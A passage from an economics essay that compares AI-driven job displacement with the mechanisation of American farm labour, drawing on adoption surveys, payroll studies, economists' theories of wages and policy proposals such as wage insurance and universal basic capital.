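Capability has changed fastest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on METR's largely software tasks this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Manuelli and Seshadri's index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. The two measures are not equivalent, because the tractor index reflects what buyers paid for better features, and nobody knows how much more a company would pay for a model that can handle tasks ten times as long. Someone also has to check the work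 of a model that fails half of the time.

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Tractors took about thirty years to reach that share of farms, while AI reached that share of businesses four years after the launch of ChatGPT. But a business counts as a user if it has AI in any one function, whereas a farmer counted only after buying a tractor.

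The survey question has also changed. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026), and about 9% of firms reported such use in mid-2025. On the broader question, the share was 17 to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so some of the apparent doubling came from the new wording. The share has since risen by about 7 percentage points in a year, compared with 2.4 points a year for tractors in the 1940s.

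Large firms are adopting AI sooner than small ones, as large farms did with machinery. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms had 32% of employees.

Many workers who use AI use it only a little. In a Gallup survey in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*), up from 45% and 10% a year earlier (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Another survey estimates that workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all working hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*).

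If the survey is right, AI already saves 2.2% of national labour, a larger share than tractors saved in 1944, twenty years after the first Farmall tractor. Tractors were then saving about 8% of the labour that farming required. Farming had about 16% of the workforce, so the saving came to roughly 1.3% of national labour.

However, time saved does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. An employer can't easily cut a post because twenty people each finish an hour early. The savings are also uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9% of workers account for more than half of the hours saved, while 55% do not use AI regularly. Some users may even work longer. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an analysis by the software company ActivTrak in which people who used AI worked 90 minutes a day more than those who did not,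 though this may be because busy people are more likely to use AI.

American companies have attributed few layoffs to AI. Wilkins reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 such job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026, with only about 1,200 in October 2026. That is some 60,000 a year, or 0.04% of the roughly 160 million Americans in work. Farming's share of employment fell about twelve times as fast between 1930 and 1960. The count relies on companies' own explanations for the cuts, and it leaves out people they would have hired if not for AI.

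### Fewer young workers hired

The clearest signs of displacement are in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers up to June 2026, to compare occupations with many tasks that AI can do ("exposed" occupations) with less exposed ones. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

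Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of it began before generative AI, it shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it persists when they exclude technology firms and when they allow for remote work and interest rates.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, identified Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and estimated the path each firm's employment had been on before then. Two years later, adopters' employment was 6% below its path relative to similar firms without AI, and by late 2025 it was 11% below. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, and again it came from less hiring. In exposed occupations, adopters' employment was 25% below trend. Firms that chose AI early may have been planning to shrink anyway, so this evidence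 too does not prove that AI caused the gap.

These firms employed too few people to affect the Danish total. But the share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The early adopters' gap took two or three years to open, and most firms now using AI have not used it that long. The absence of economy-wide job losses in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that there will be none in 2028.

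Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 between earlier summers and the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This does not rule out a loss of programming jobs, since graduates who fail to get one may take other work. That would resemble farming, where about 70% of the long decline came from young people entering other work as older farmers retired.

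Call centres are the best current example of a whole occupation in decline. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after eight consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline, the latest of which was the steepest. Headcount has fallen by only about 2% a year since the peak. But in the Philippines, the outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

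### Do the tractor's obstacles apply to AI?

The early tractor could not weed corn, so corn farmers still needed horses. AI has a similar limitation because developers train models by trial and error against a score, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

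Software work may therefore be AI's equivalent of wheat, the first crop to be mechanised. An office that automates most of a job may still need the worker for the rest. But Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. The tractor's narrow design also explains only about a decade of delay in one region.

The savings from AI are large enough to attract employers, but a large saving alone does not guarantee a change within five years. The head of the outsourcing company TaskUs, quoted by Revelio Labs, thinks AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%. In 1949, picking machines cut harvesting costs for western cotton growers by 47%, but the share of the crop there picked by machine took 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

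Cheap horses helped delay the switch to tractors, and lower wages in Telangana gave farmers less reason to rent the new seeder. Falling pay for office workers could slow the adoption of AI in the same way, but neither the American nor the Danish payroll data show pay responding to AI so far.

An employer who wants AI does not have to wait for a team of horses to wear out, and most offices already have the computers, but employers do have to change how they organise work. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that the benefits are concentrated in individual tasks more than in broader workplace systems. About half of the Danish adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them. Employers may also keep people they no longer strictly need, as some Delta planters did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman expects another year of little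 hiring and few layoffs.

That delay could end suddenly. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until recessions, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In the Depression, landowners dismissed sharecroppers when there was little other work. A recession could compress several years of AI displacement into a single year, when displaced workers would find it hardest to get another job.

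Credit matters less for adopting AI than it did for buying tractors, because a business can pay by the month and switch to a better model when one appears. Developers and data centre owners make the heavy investments, so shortages of chips or electricity could still hold AI back, as wartime limits on production held back the tractor.

### Amodei's forecast as a yearly pace

Amodei forecast in January 2026 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. To compare this with farming, we need to know how many such jobs there are, and there is no agreed definition. Suppose they make up 10% of employment. Then:

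yearly loss = (share of employment × fraction displaced) ÷ years

If entry-level white-collar jobs make up 10% of employment, losing half of them would equal 5 percentage points of employment, or 1 point a year if the losses were spread over five years and 5 points if they all came in one. If the share were 6%, the five-year pace would be 0.6 points a year, and at 15% it would be 1.5 points.

The table compares this with the farm record. The last column shows how fast each group lost what remained of its work. For cotton and tomatoes, "work" means the share of the crop that people picked by hand, which is not quite the same as jobs. The page reporting Goldman's forecast gives no period, so ten years is an assumption.

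| | Points of total employment lost per year | Part of the remaining work lost per year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US farming, 1945–70 | 0.5 | 5 |
| South Korean farming, 1963–90 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Southern croppers and tenants, 1950–70 | n/a | 9 |
| Hand-picked cotton, South Carolina, 1961–69 | n/a | 24 |
| Hand-picked processing tomatoes, California, 1964–68 | n/a | 52 |
| Call centres worldwide, 2023–26 | n/a | 2 |
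| Goldman's forecast of one in 11 workers, if over ten years | 0.9 | n/a |
| Amodei's forecast, over five years | 1.0 | 13 |
| Amodei's forecast, over one year | 5.0 | 50 |

For the workers affected, even the fastest version of Amodei's forecast has a precedent in the California tomato harvest, and the five-year version would be slower than the loss of hand picking in South Carolina. But displacement in American farming never affected such a large part of the workforce at that speed. About 50,000 people picked California's processing tomatoes in 1964, while 5% of American workers today is about 8 million people.

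The national farm figures were low because crops and regions mechanised at different times. Suppose five occupations each have 2% of all jobs and each lose 80% of them over eight years. If they decline one after another, the economy loses 0.2% of its original jobs a year for 40 years. If they decline together, it loses 1% a year for eight years, although no single occupation declines any faster. A tractor designed for Kansas wheat was of little use in Mississippi, but companies everywhere can get the same AI model on the day of its release. The national speed of AI displacement therefore depends largely on how many occupations it affects at once. Wilkins reports that Goldman's analysts still found the effects limited to a few industries in August 2026, but by October saw them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

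The data so far show displacement well below the pace Amodei forecast. If people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up about 3% of employment, a 19% shortfall is 0.6 percentage points of total employment over three and a half years, or 0.16 points a year, even if AI caused all of it. The shortfall was 16% in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' November 2025 version, which used data up to September 2025, so it has been growing by about 4 points a year. At that rate it would not reach 50% until about 2034, three years after Amodei's latest date. This estimate is rough because the sample changed between versions, and the shortfall could grow faster as models improve. But the one-year version of the forecast has almost certainly failed. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he also expected more displacement by now.

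### Does slow growth protect workers?

The Economist argues that AI would replace workers gradually, because replacing them quickly would require output per person to grow faster than Gordon's historical limit of about 2.5% a year.

Many workers can be displaced without growth rising much. Farm workers in 1930 produced far less than the average American worker, so many of them could leave farming with little effect on the growth rate. The same could happen with entry-level office work. Suppose AI takes over the work of 5% of employees in five years, at no cost, and that these employees earn two thirds of the average wage. If wages make up 60% of national output, their pay comes to about 2% of output. Even if all of them found equally productive work elsewhere, growth would rise by only 0.4 percentage points a year. An economy already growing by 2% per person would stay below Gordon's limit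 while Amodei's forecast came true. If the workers found no other jobs, growth might not rise at all. The Economist's other warning signs, such as weak wages and heavy job losses in many industries, would be more useful than growth.

Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar explain in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024) why an economy may take decades to adjust to a new technology. The economy adjusts as existing workers move into the jobs the technology favours and as young people train for them. If those jobs need skills very different from the ones people already have, few older workers can move. The few people who have the skills earn much more, and most of the change comes only as new generations enter the workforce. They found that in rich countries, recent technologies favouring cognitive work drew young people into such jobs but had little effect on older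 workers.

This fits what happened in farming, and perhaps the early use of AI, since Lazer and colleagues found that time savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority. But jobs can disappear quickly even when workers adjust slowly. South Carolina's cotton pickers lost their work in eight years, whether or not they had learned other skills. The adjustment to AI could be even slower, because in this theory young people adapt by training for the jobs that are growing, and many learn those skills in entry-level posts that employers now seem to be filling less often.

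### The two claims about speed

The farm record supports the claim that displacement is slow, but only for the economy as a whole. Farming's share of national employment never fell by more than about half a percentage point a year over any long period, and its decline did not cause lasting mass unemployment. But most people left farming when other jobs were plentiful, and the movement off farms almost stopped in the early 1930s, when jobs were scarce. The record therefore does not show that an economy could avoid mass unemployment if jobs disappeared faster than new ones opened.

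The decline of farm labour shows that workers don't always get much warning before their jobs disappear. Hand picking in South Carolina had barely changed by 1960 but was almost gone by 1969. The record also shows that job losses can be slow to follow even when technology advances rapidly. The Farmall tractor could do most of the work on a corn farm in 1925, but the number of American farm workers stayed fairly steady for another fifteen years.

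We can partly test Amodei's forecast of the speed of AI displacement against the farm record. A loss of about 1 percentage point of employment a year would be twice the American farm pace, but slower than South Korea's. That rate is plausible if AI reaches many office occupations at once, though the evidence from 2026 does not yet show that happening. None of these farm transitions had a loss as large as 5 points in a single year.

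The farm record cannot test Amodei's stronger argument, which is about breadth, because every farm machine did only a narrow range of work.

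## Would workers displaced by AI have somewhere to go, and would the gains reach them?

Most Americans who left farming found other work because farm machinery could not do jobs such as factory work, bookkeeping and nursing. The gains also spread widely, since competition between farmers turned much of the saving from machinery into cheaper food. AI, however, might also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. A few companies own the most advanced systems, so less of the saving might reach consumers through lower prices.

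### Could people go the way of horses?

The comparison between workers and horses, which Wassily Leontief made famous, runs as follows:

1. Horses had one kind of work to sell, pulling and carrying.
2. For decades, new technology did not reduce demand for it. Railways replaced stagecoaches, but the number of American horses and mules still grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900.
3. The internal combustion engine then did the same work more cheaply in towns as well as on farms, so a horse that lost one job had no other to go to.
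4. Nobody keeps a working horse that earns less than its feed costs. Falling horse prices therefore only delayed the change, and the number of horses collapsed.
5. People can sell mental work as well as muscle, so earlier machines did not make them redundant. If computers do mental work more cheaply too, people will be in the horses' position.

The figure in the second step comes from Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). It weakens any argument from history alone, because someone in 1900 would have had sixty years of evidence that new technology was good for horses.

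The last step was wrong, or at least premature, when Leontief relied on it in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979). He pointed out that a million long-distance calls had once needed several thousand operators and now needed a few dozen. He thought a general wage cut would only temporarily slow the replacement of workers by machines. But the number of employed Americans has grown by more than half since then, because computers could not do most of the jobs that employers later created.

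Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that people, unlike horses, can do many things that machines can't yet do, and that customers value human company, such as that of a good teacher or barman. They add that people can own capital, vote and revolt. They write that Leontief missed such differences, but he had noted in 1979 that people "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote". He expected the market to need fewer workers and wanted governments to respond with shorter hours and income support.

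Owning capital and voting could help people live without wages, but would not make anyone want to hire them. Property does seem to protect people, since Midwestern farm families who owned land fared better than sharecroppers. Many workers today are closer to the sharecroppers, because wealth is so concentrated. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. But workers today have more political power than most Black sharecroppers, whom southern states kept from voting.

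### Will people still be scarce?

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI could remove the scarcity that makes workers valuable. In his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, he says that land was the scarce resource before the Industrial Revolution, and workers earned little more than they needed to survive. Machines then multiplied faster than the people needed to run them, so wages rose. With AI, a company that needed more labour could build another data centre or robot.

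In Korinek's account, better technology and more machines raise wages by making workers more productive. Automation lowers wages, because an employer won't pay a person much more than it would cost to use a machine for the same job. In one of Korinek's simulations, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then collapse.

An example with made-up figures shows how this could happen. Suppose each unit of output takes a year's work on each of ten tasks. The economy has 100 workers and 400 machines, and a machine does as much as a person at any task it can do.

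| Tasks machines can do | Output (units) | Machines in use | Pay per worker (units) | Workers' share of output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 7 | 33 | 233 | 0.33 | 100 |
| 9 | 50 | 400 | 0.10 | 20 |

With seven tasks automated, many machines stand idle because there aren't enough people for the other three. Workers are scarce, so they receive all the gains. With nine automated, the last task needs only 50 workers, and the other 50 have to compete with machines. Employers could replace any worker with one of those 50, so they pay all 100 only what they would pay to use a machine. Pay is back at its starting level, even though output is five times what it was.

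The turning point in the example is at eight tasks, but with 900 machines it would be at nine. Korinek's 80% also depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it is not a forecast. The more important result is that wages rise before they fall, so good pay and full employment today would fit Korinek's theory as well as a more hopeful one. Farm pay rose as farm jobs disappeared, but workers were still scarce then because farm machines could not do most of the economy's work.

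One objection is that people would still have a comparative advantage. Machines may be better than people at everything, but by more in some tasks than in others, so people can specialise in the tasks where the gap is smallest and trade. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that wages could rise in this way even if workers' share of income became small, but it also accepts that wages could fall to zero. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how that might happen if AI could do all human work but another essential resource, such as land, remained scarce.

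Horses are a better analogy for the pessimistic case. Some farm jobs still suited them after the tractor arrived, but the land that grew their feed was worth more growing food for people. Comparative advantage implies that someone will have a use for a worker, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover the cost of living. Korinek expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, which could make food harder to afford because producing it takes a lot of energy.

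David Autor, an economist at MIT, thinks new kinds of expertise will keep people valuable for longer. Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60% of American workers in 2018 worked in specialities that had not existed in 1940. Automation can also raise pay in the jobs it affects. Between 1980 and 2018, software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, whose wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. It took over the harder tasks of inventory clerks, whose numbers grew by 175% because more people could do the remaining tasks, but their wages fell by 13%.

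Autor and Thompson are confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They accept that AI might eventually leave human labour with no scarcity value, so they disagree with Korinek mostly about how likely that is and how soon it might happen. They also warn that new expertise usually benefits people other than those who lost their work, which fits the move out of farming, where new generations played a large part.

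English textiles provide a better precedent than farming for Amodei's fear that AI will also take over the new jobs. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes how, in the late eighteenth century, spinning machines displaced people who spun yarn at home. Many moved into hand weaving, which was growing because yarn had become cheap. Power looms arrived about a generation later, and each could do the work of 10 to 20 hand weavers. The weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 in 1820, and the factories created few jobs for them. AI could repeat this sequence in years instead of decades if it learns new work soon after people do.

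Displaced office workers would most obviously turn to physical work. Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely mental work. Farming's share of employment fell by more than that between 1900 and 1970, though over a much longer period. But building firms, care homes and kitchens might pay less than offices did. When Brazilian soy farms needed fewer workers, local factories hired many of them at lower wages. Many older workers would struggle to switch. And if robots become capable and cheap, these physical jobs could disappear too.

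The claim that machines will replace workers as they replaced horses is therefore unproven. It would hold only if machines could do nearly all work, including physical work, for less than it costs a person to live. But the experience of farmers doesn't refute it, because they moved to jobs that the machines of their time could not do.

### Would cheaper work mean more of it?

If AI still leaves people part of each job, the number of jobs depends on demand. Amodei made the hopeful case at a public event in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He was relying on the Jevons paradox, expecting customers to buy more of the work once it was cheaper.

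If each worker produces ten times as much, an industry keeps all its workers only if customers buy ten times as much. Food purchases grew far less than that, because demand for food is inelastic. The next table, also illustrative, shows how many jobs are left in an industry where labour used to be the only cost and AI now does 90% of the work.

| Jobs left, as a percentage of the original number | Price elasticity 0.5 | Price elasticity 1 | Price elasticity 1.5 |
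|---|---|---|---|
| AI costs almost nothing, so the price falls by 90% | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| The AI supplier charges half of the saving, so the price falls by 45% | 13 | 18 | 25 |

In the best case, the industry's jobs triple, but if the AI supplier charges half of the saving, three quarters of them disappear instead. The Jevons paradox therefore depends on competition between AI companies as well as on customer demand. It also depends on how much of the job people keep. If AI later did 99% of it, sales would have to reach a hundred times their original level to keep everyone employed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but that growth didn't keep horses in work.

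Elasticity probably varies widely between kinds of office work. Few people would contact a call centre more often because its calls were cheaper to answer. Many people do without a lawyer or custom software because of the price, so demand for these could grow a lot if prices fell. Amodei gave no measured elasticity for any of these services. If AI advances as fast as he expects, new demand might come too late for those who lose their jobs first.

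Weak demand in one industry need not reduce jobs overall, because customers can spend what they save on something else. The economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift this way with AI, as it did when farm work declined. *What will be scarce?*, by Imas, cites research that attributes more than 75% of past shifts between sectors to people wanting different things as they grew richer. Imas predicts that people will increasingly want services valued partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, therapy, hospitality and craft work.

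In an experiment that Imas describes, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a human made it, but by only 21% if AI did. This is some evidence that people value human work for its own sake, but it doesn't show how many workers this preference could support. Imas does not claim that workers would keep their present share of income, and is more worried about poorer countries that make standard goods for rich ones. Customers would also need money to spend on these services, so the prediction depends on the gains from AI reaching a large part of the population.

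### Who owns the machines?

In 1954, farmers owned tractors on 2.7 million farms, whereas a handful of companies with small staffs now own the best AI models. In *What if labor becomes unnecessary* (Autor, Korinek and Sarin, 2026), a New York Times discussion, one of the three economists calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had seven or eight employees for every billion dollars of market value, compared with 2,200 at Walmart and about 3,000 at Ford.

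These figures make the contrast with farming look sharper than it is. AI companies are more like Deere and International Harvester than like farmers, and there were few tractor makers too. Tractor makers kept only a small part of the gain because they competed to sell to farmers, who then competed with each other. A high market value also reflects what investors hope a company will earn, not what it has already taken from anyone. Korinek thinks much of the value from cheap AI could go to consumers.

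Most businesses rent AI, so a supplier with few rivals could later raise its price and take more of what they save by using it. Farmers who bought tractors did not face this risk, because they owned the machines. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a competitive AI industry with a monopoly. In the model, a monopolist charges more, so employers adopt less AI and displace fewer workers. Pay is more equal as a result, but the economy produces less.

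Even with full competition in the model, AI engineers' wages rise faster than national output, the wages of workers such as nurses and managers keep pace with it, and the wages of people whose work AI can do fall. The model assumes that everyone finds a job, so it may understate the losses. The gains from farming were also uneven, despite its millions of owners, because sharecroppers and pickers owned neither land nor machines.

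### What farm policy suggests about proposals for AI

The history of farm labour gives good support to Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that institutions decide who gains from a machine. New Deal payments went mainly to landowners, and Congress left farm workers out of the laws that protected other employees. But technology deserves more of the blame for cotton pickers' lost work than the Economic Policy Institute gives it for weak pay in recent decades. By 1964 hand picking in the West cost three times as much as machine picking, and no labour law could have kept many pickers at work for long at that price.

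The Institute proposes strengthening workers' bargaining power, a remedy that resembles the labour laws that reached farms late or not at all. The 1967 minimum wage raised pay in laundries and hospitals, which still needed their workers, but Delta planters could replace theirs with weedkiller. Bargaining power therefore seems to help most before employers have a cheap replacement for workers. We can't tell from the record what strong farm unions would have achieved, because federal law never protected them.

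Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want governments to influence which machines companies build. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable, and they think only technology that creates new tasks always does so. One of their examples is aircraft maintenance, where an AI system could show an untrained person which screw to turn or help a trained mechanic diagnose harder faults. They think companies invest too little in the second kind of system, partly because managers want workers who are easier to replace.

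Their nine proposals include research grants, stricter antitrust enforcement and a greater say for workers. They would also tax labour and software more equally, because the current American tax system favours automation. Government could start in health care and education, where it already pays much of the bill.

Public research on the tomato harvester suggests that governments can steer technology, but also that they may steer it towards the groups they listen to, since growers advised the scientists and farm workers did not. Badly designed incentives can also hurt workers, as New Deal cotton payments did by giving landowners a reason to dismiss sharecroppers. Nobody tried to invent farm machines that would make hired workers more valuable, so we can't tell from this history whether that would have worked.

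The economist Joshua Gans argues in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that the term "pro-worker AI" is unclear. The same problem arises with the tractor, which made skilled farmers more productive but sharecroppers unnecessary, so whether it was pro-worker depends on which group we consider.

Governments could share the gains through taxes and transfers, without trying to change the technology. Jackson and Kanik find that AI could leave every group of workers better off if governments taxed the winners and compensated the losers. If one company dominated AI, taxing its profits would not raise enough to compensate displaced workers at first, because their losses would grow faster than those profits. Governments would also have to tax highly paid workers who benefit from AI. Korinek adds that governments now rely mainly on taxing labour, so falling wages would shrink their revenue when they needed it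 most. He would first move taxes to consumption, and eventually to AI itself.

The tomato harvester also saved enough money to compensate the pickers, but nobody compensated them. Even a willing government would have struggled to decide which casual workers qualified. American aid for workers displaced by trade later had a similar problem. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said at the event with Amodei that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get. A payment to everyone would avoid the need to decide who qualifies. It would also give less discretion to local officials, who in the rural South had often let planters decide who received help.

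Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, has better evidence. Autor and Thompson describe an American scheme that paid workers displaced by trade half the difference between their old and new wages. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. Wage insurance could have helped many people who left farms in the 1950s. It would have done little in the early 1930s, when there were few jobs to take, and it would do little if AI made most human work unnecessary.

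Autor and Thompson's preferred response to that possibility is universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of productive assets from birth. Alaska does something similar on a small scale with its oil revenue, paying each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Farm families' experience supports the idea that owners cope better with displacement than people who have only their labour to sell. But the shares would have to be large, and owners would need protection from having to sell them cheaply in a bad year. Autor and Thompson expect that ownership would take several decades to spread widely, even if the government started now with young people and newborns. That would be too late for most people who lose their jobs to AI in the next ten years.
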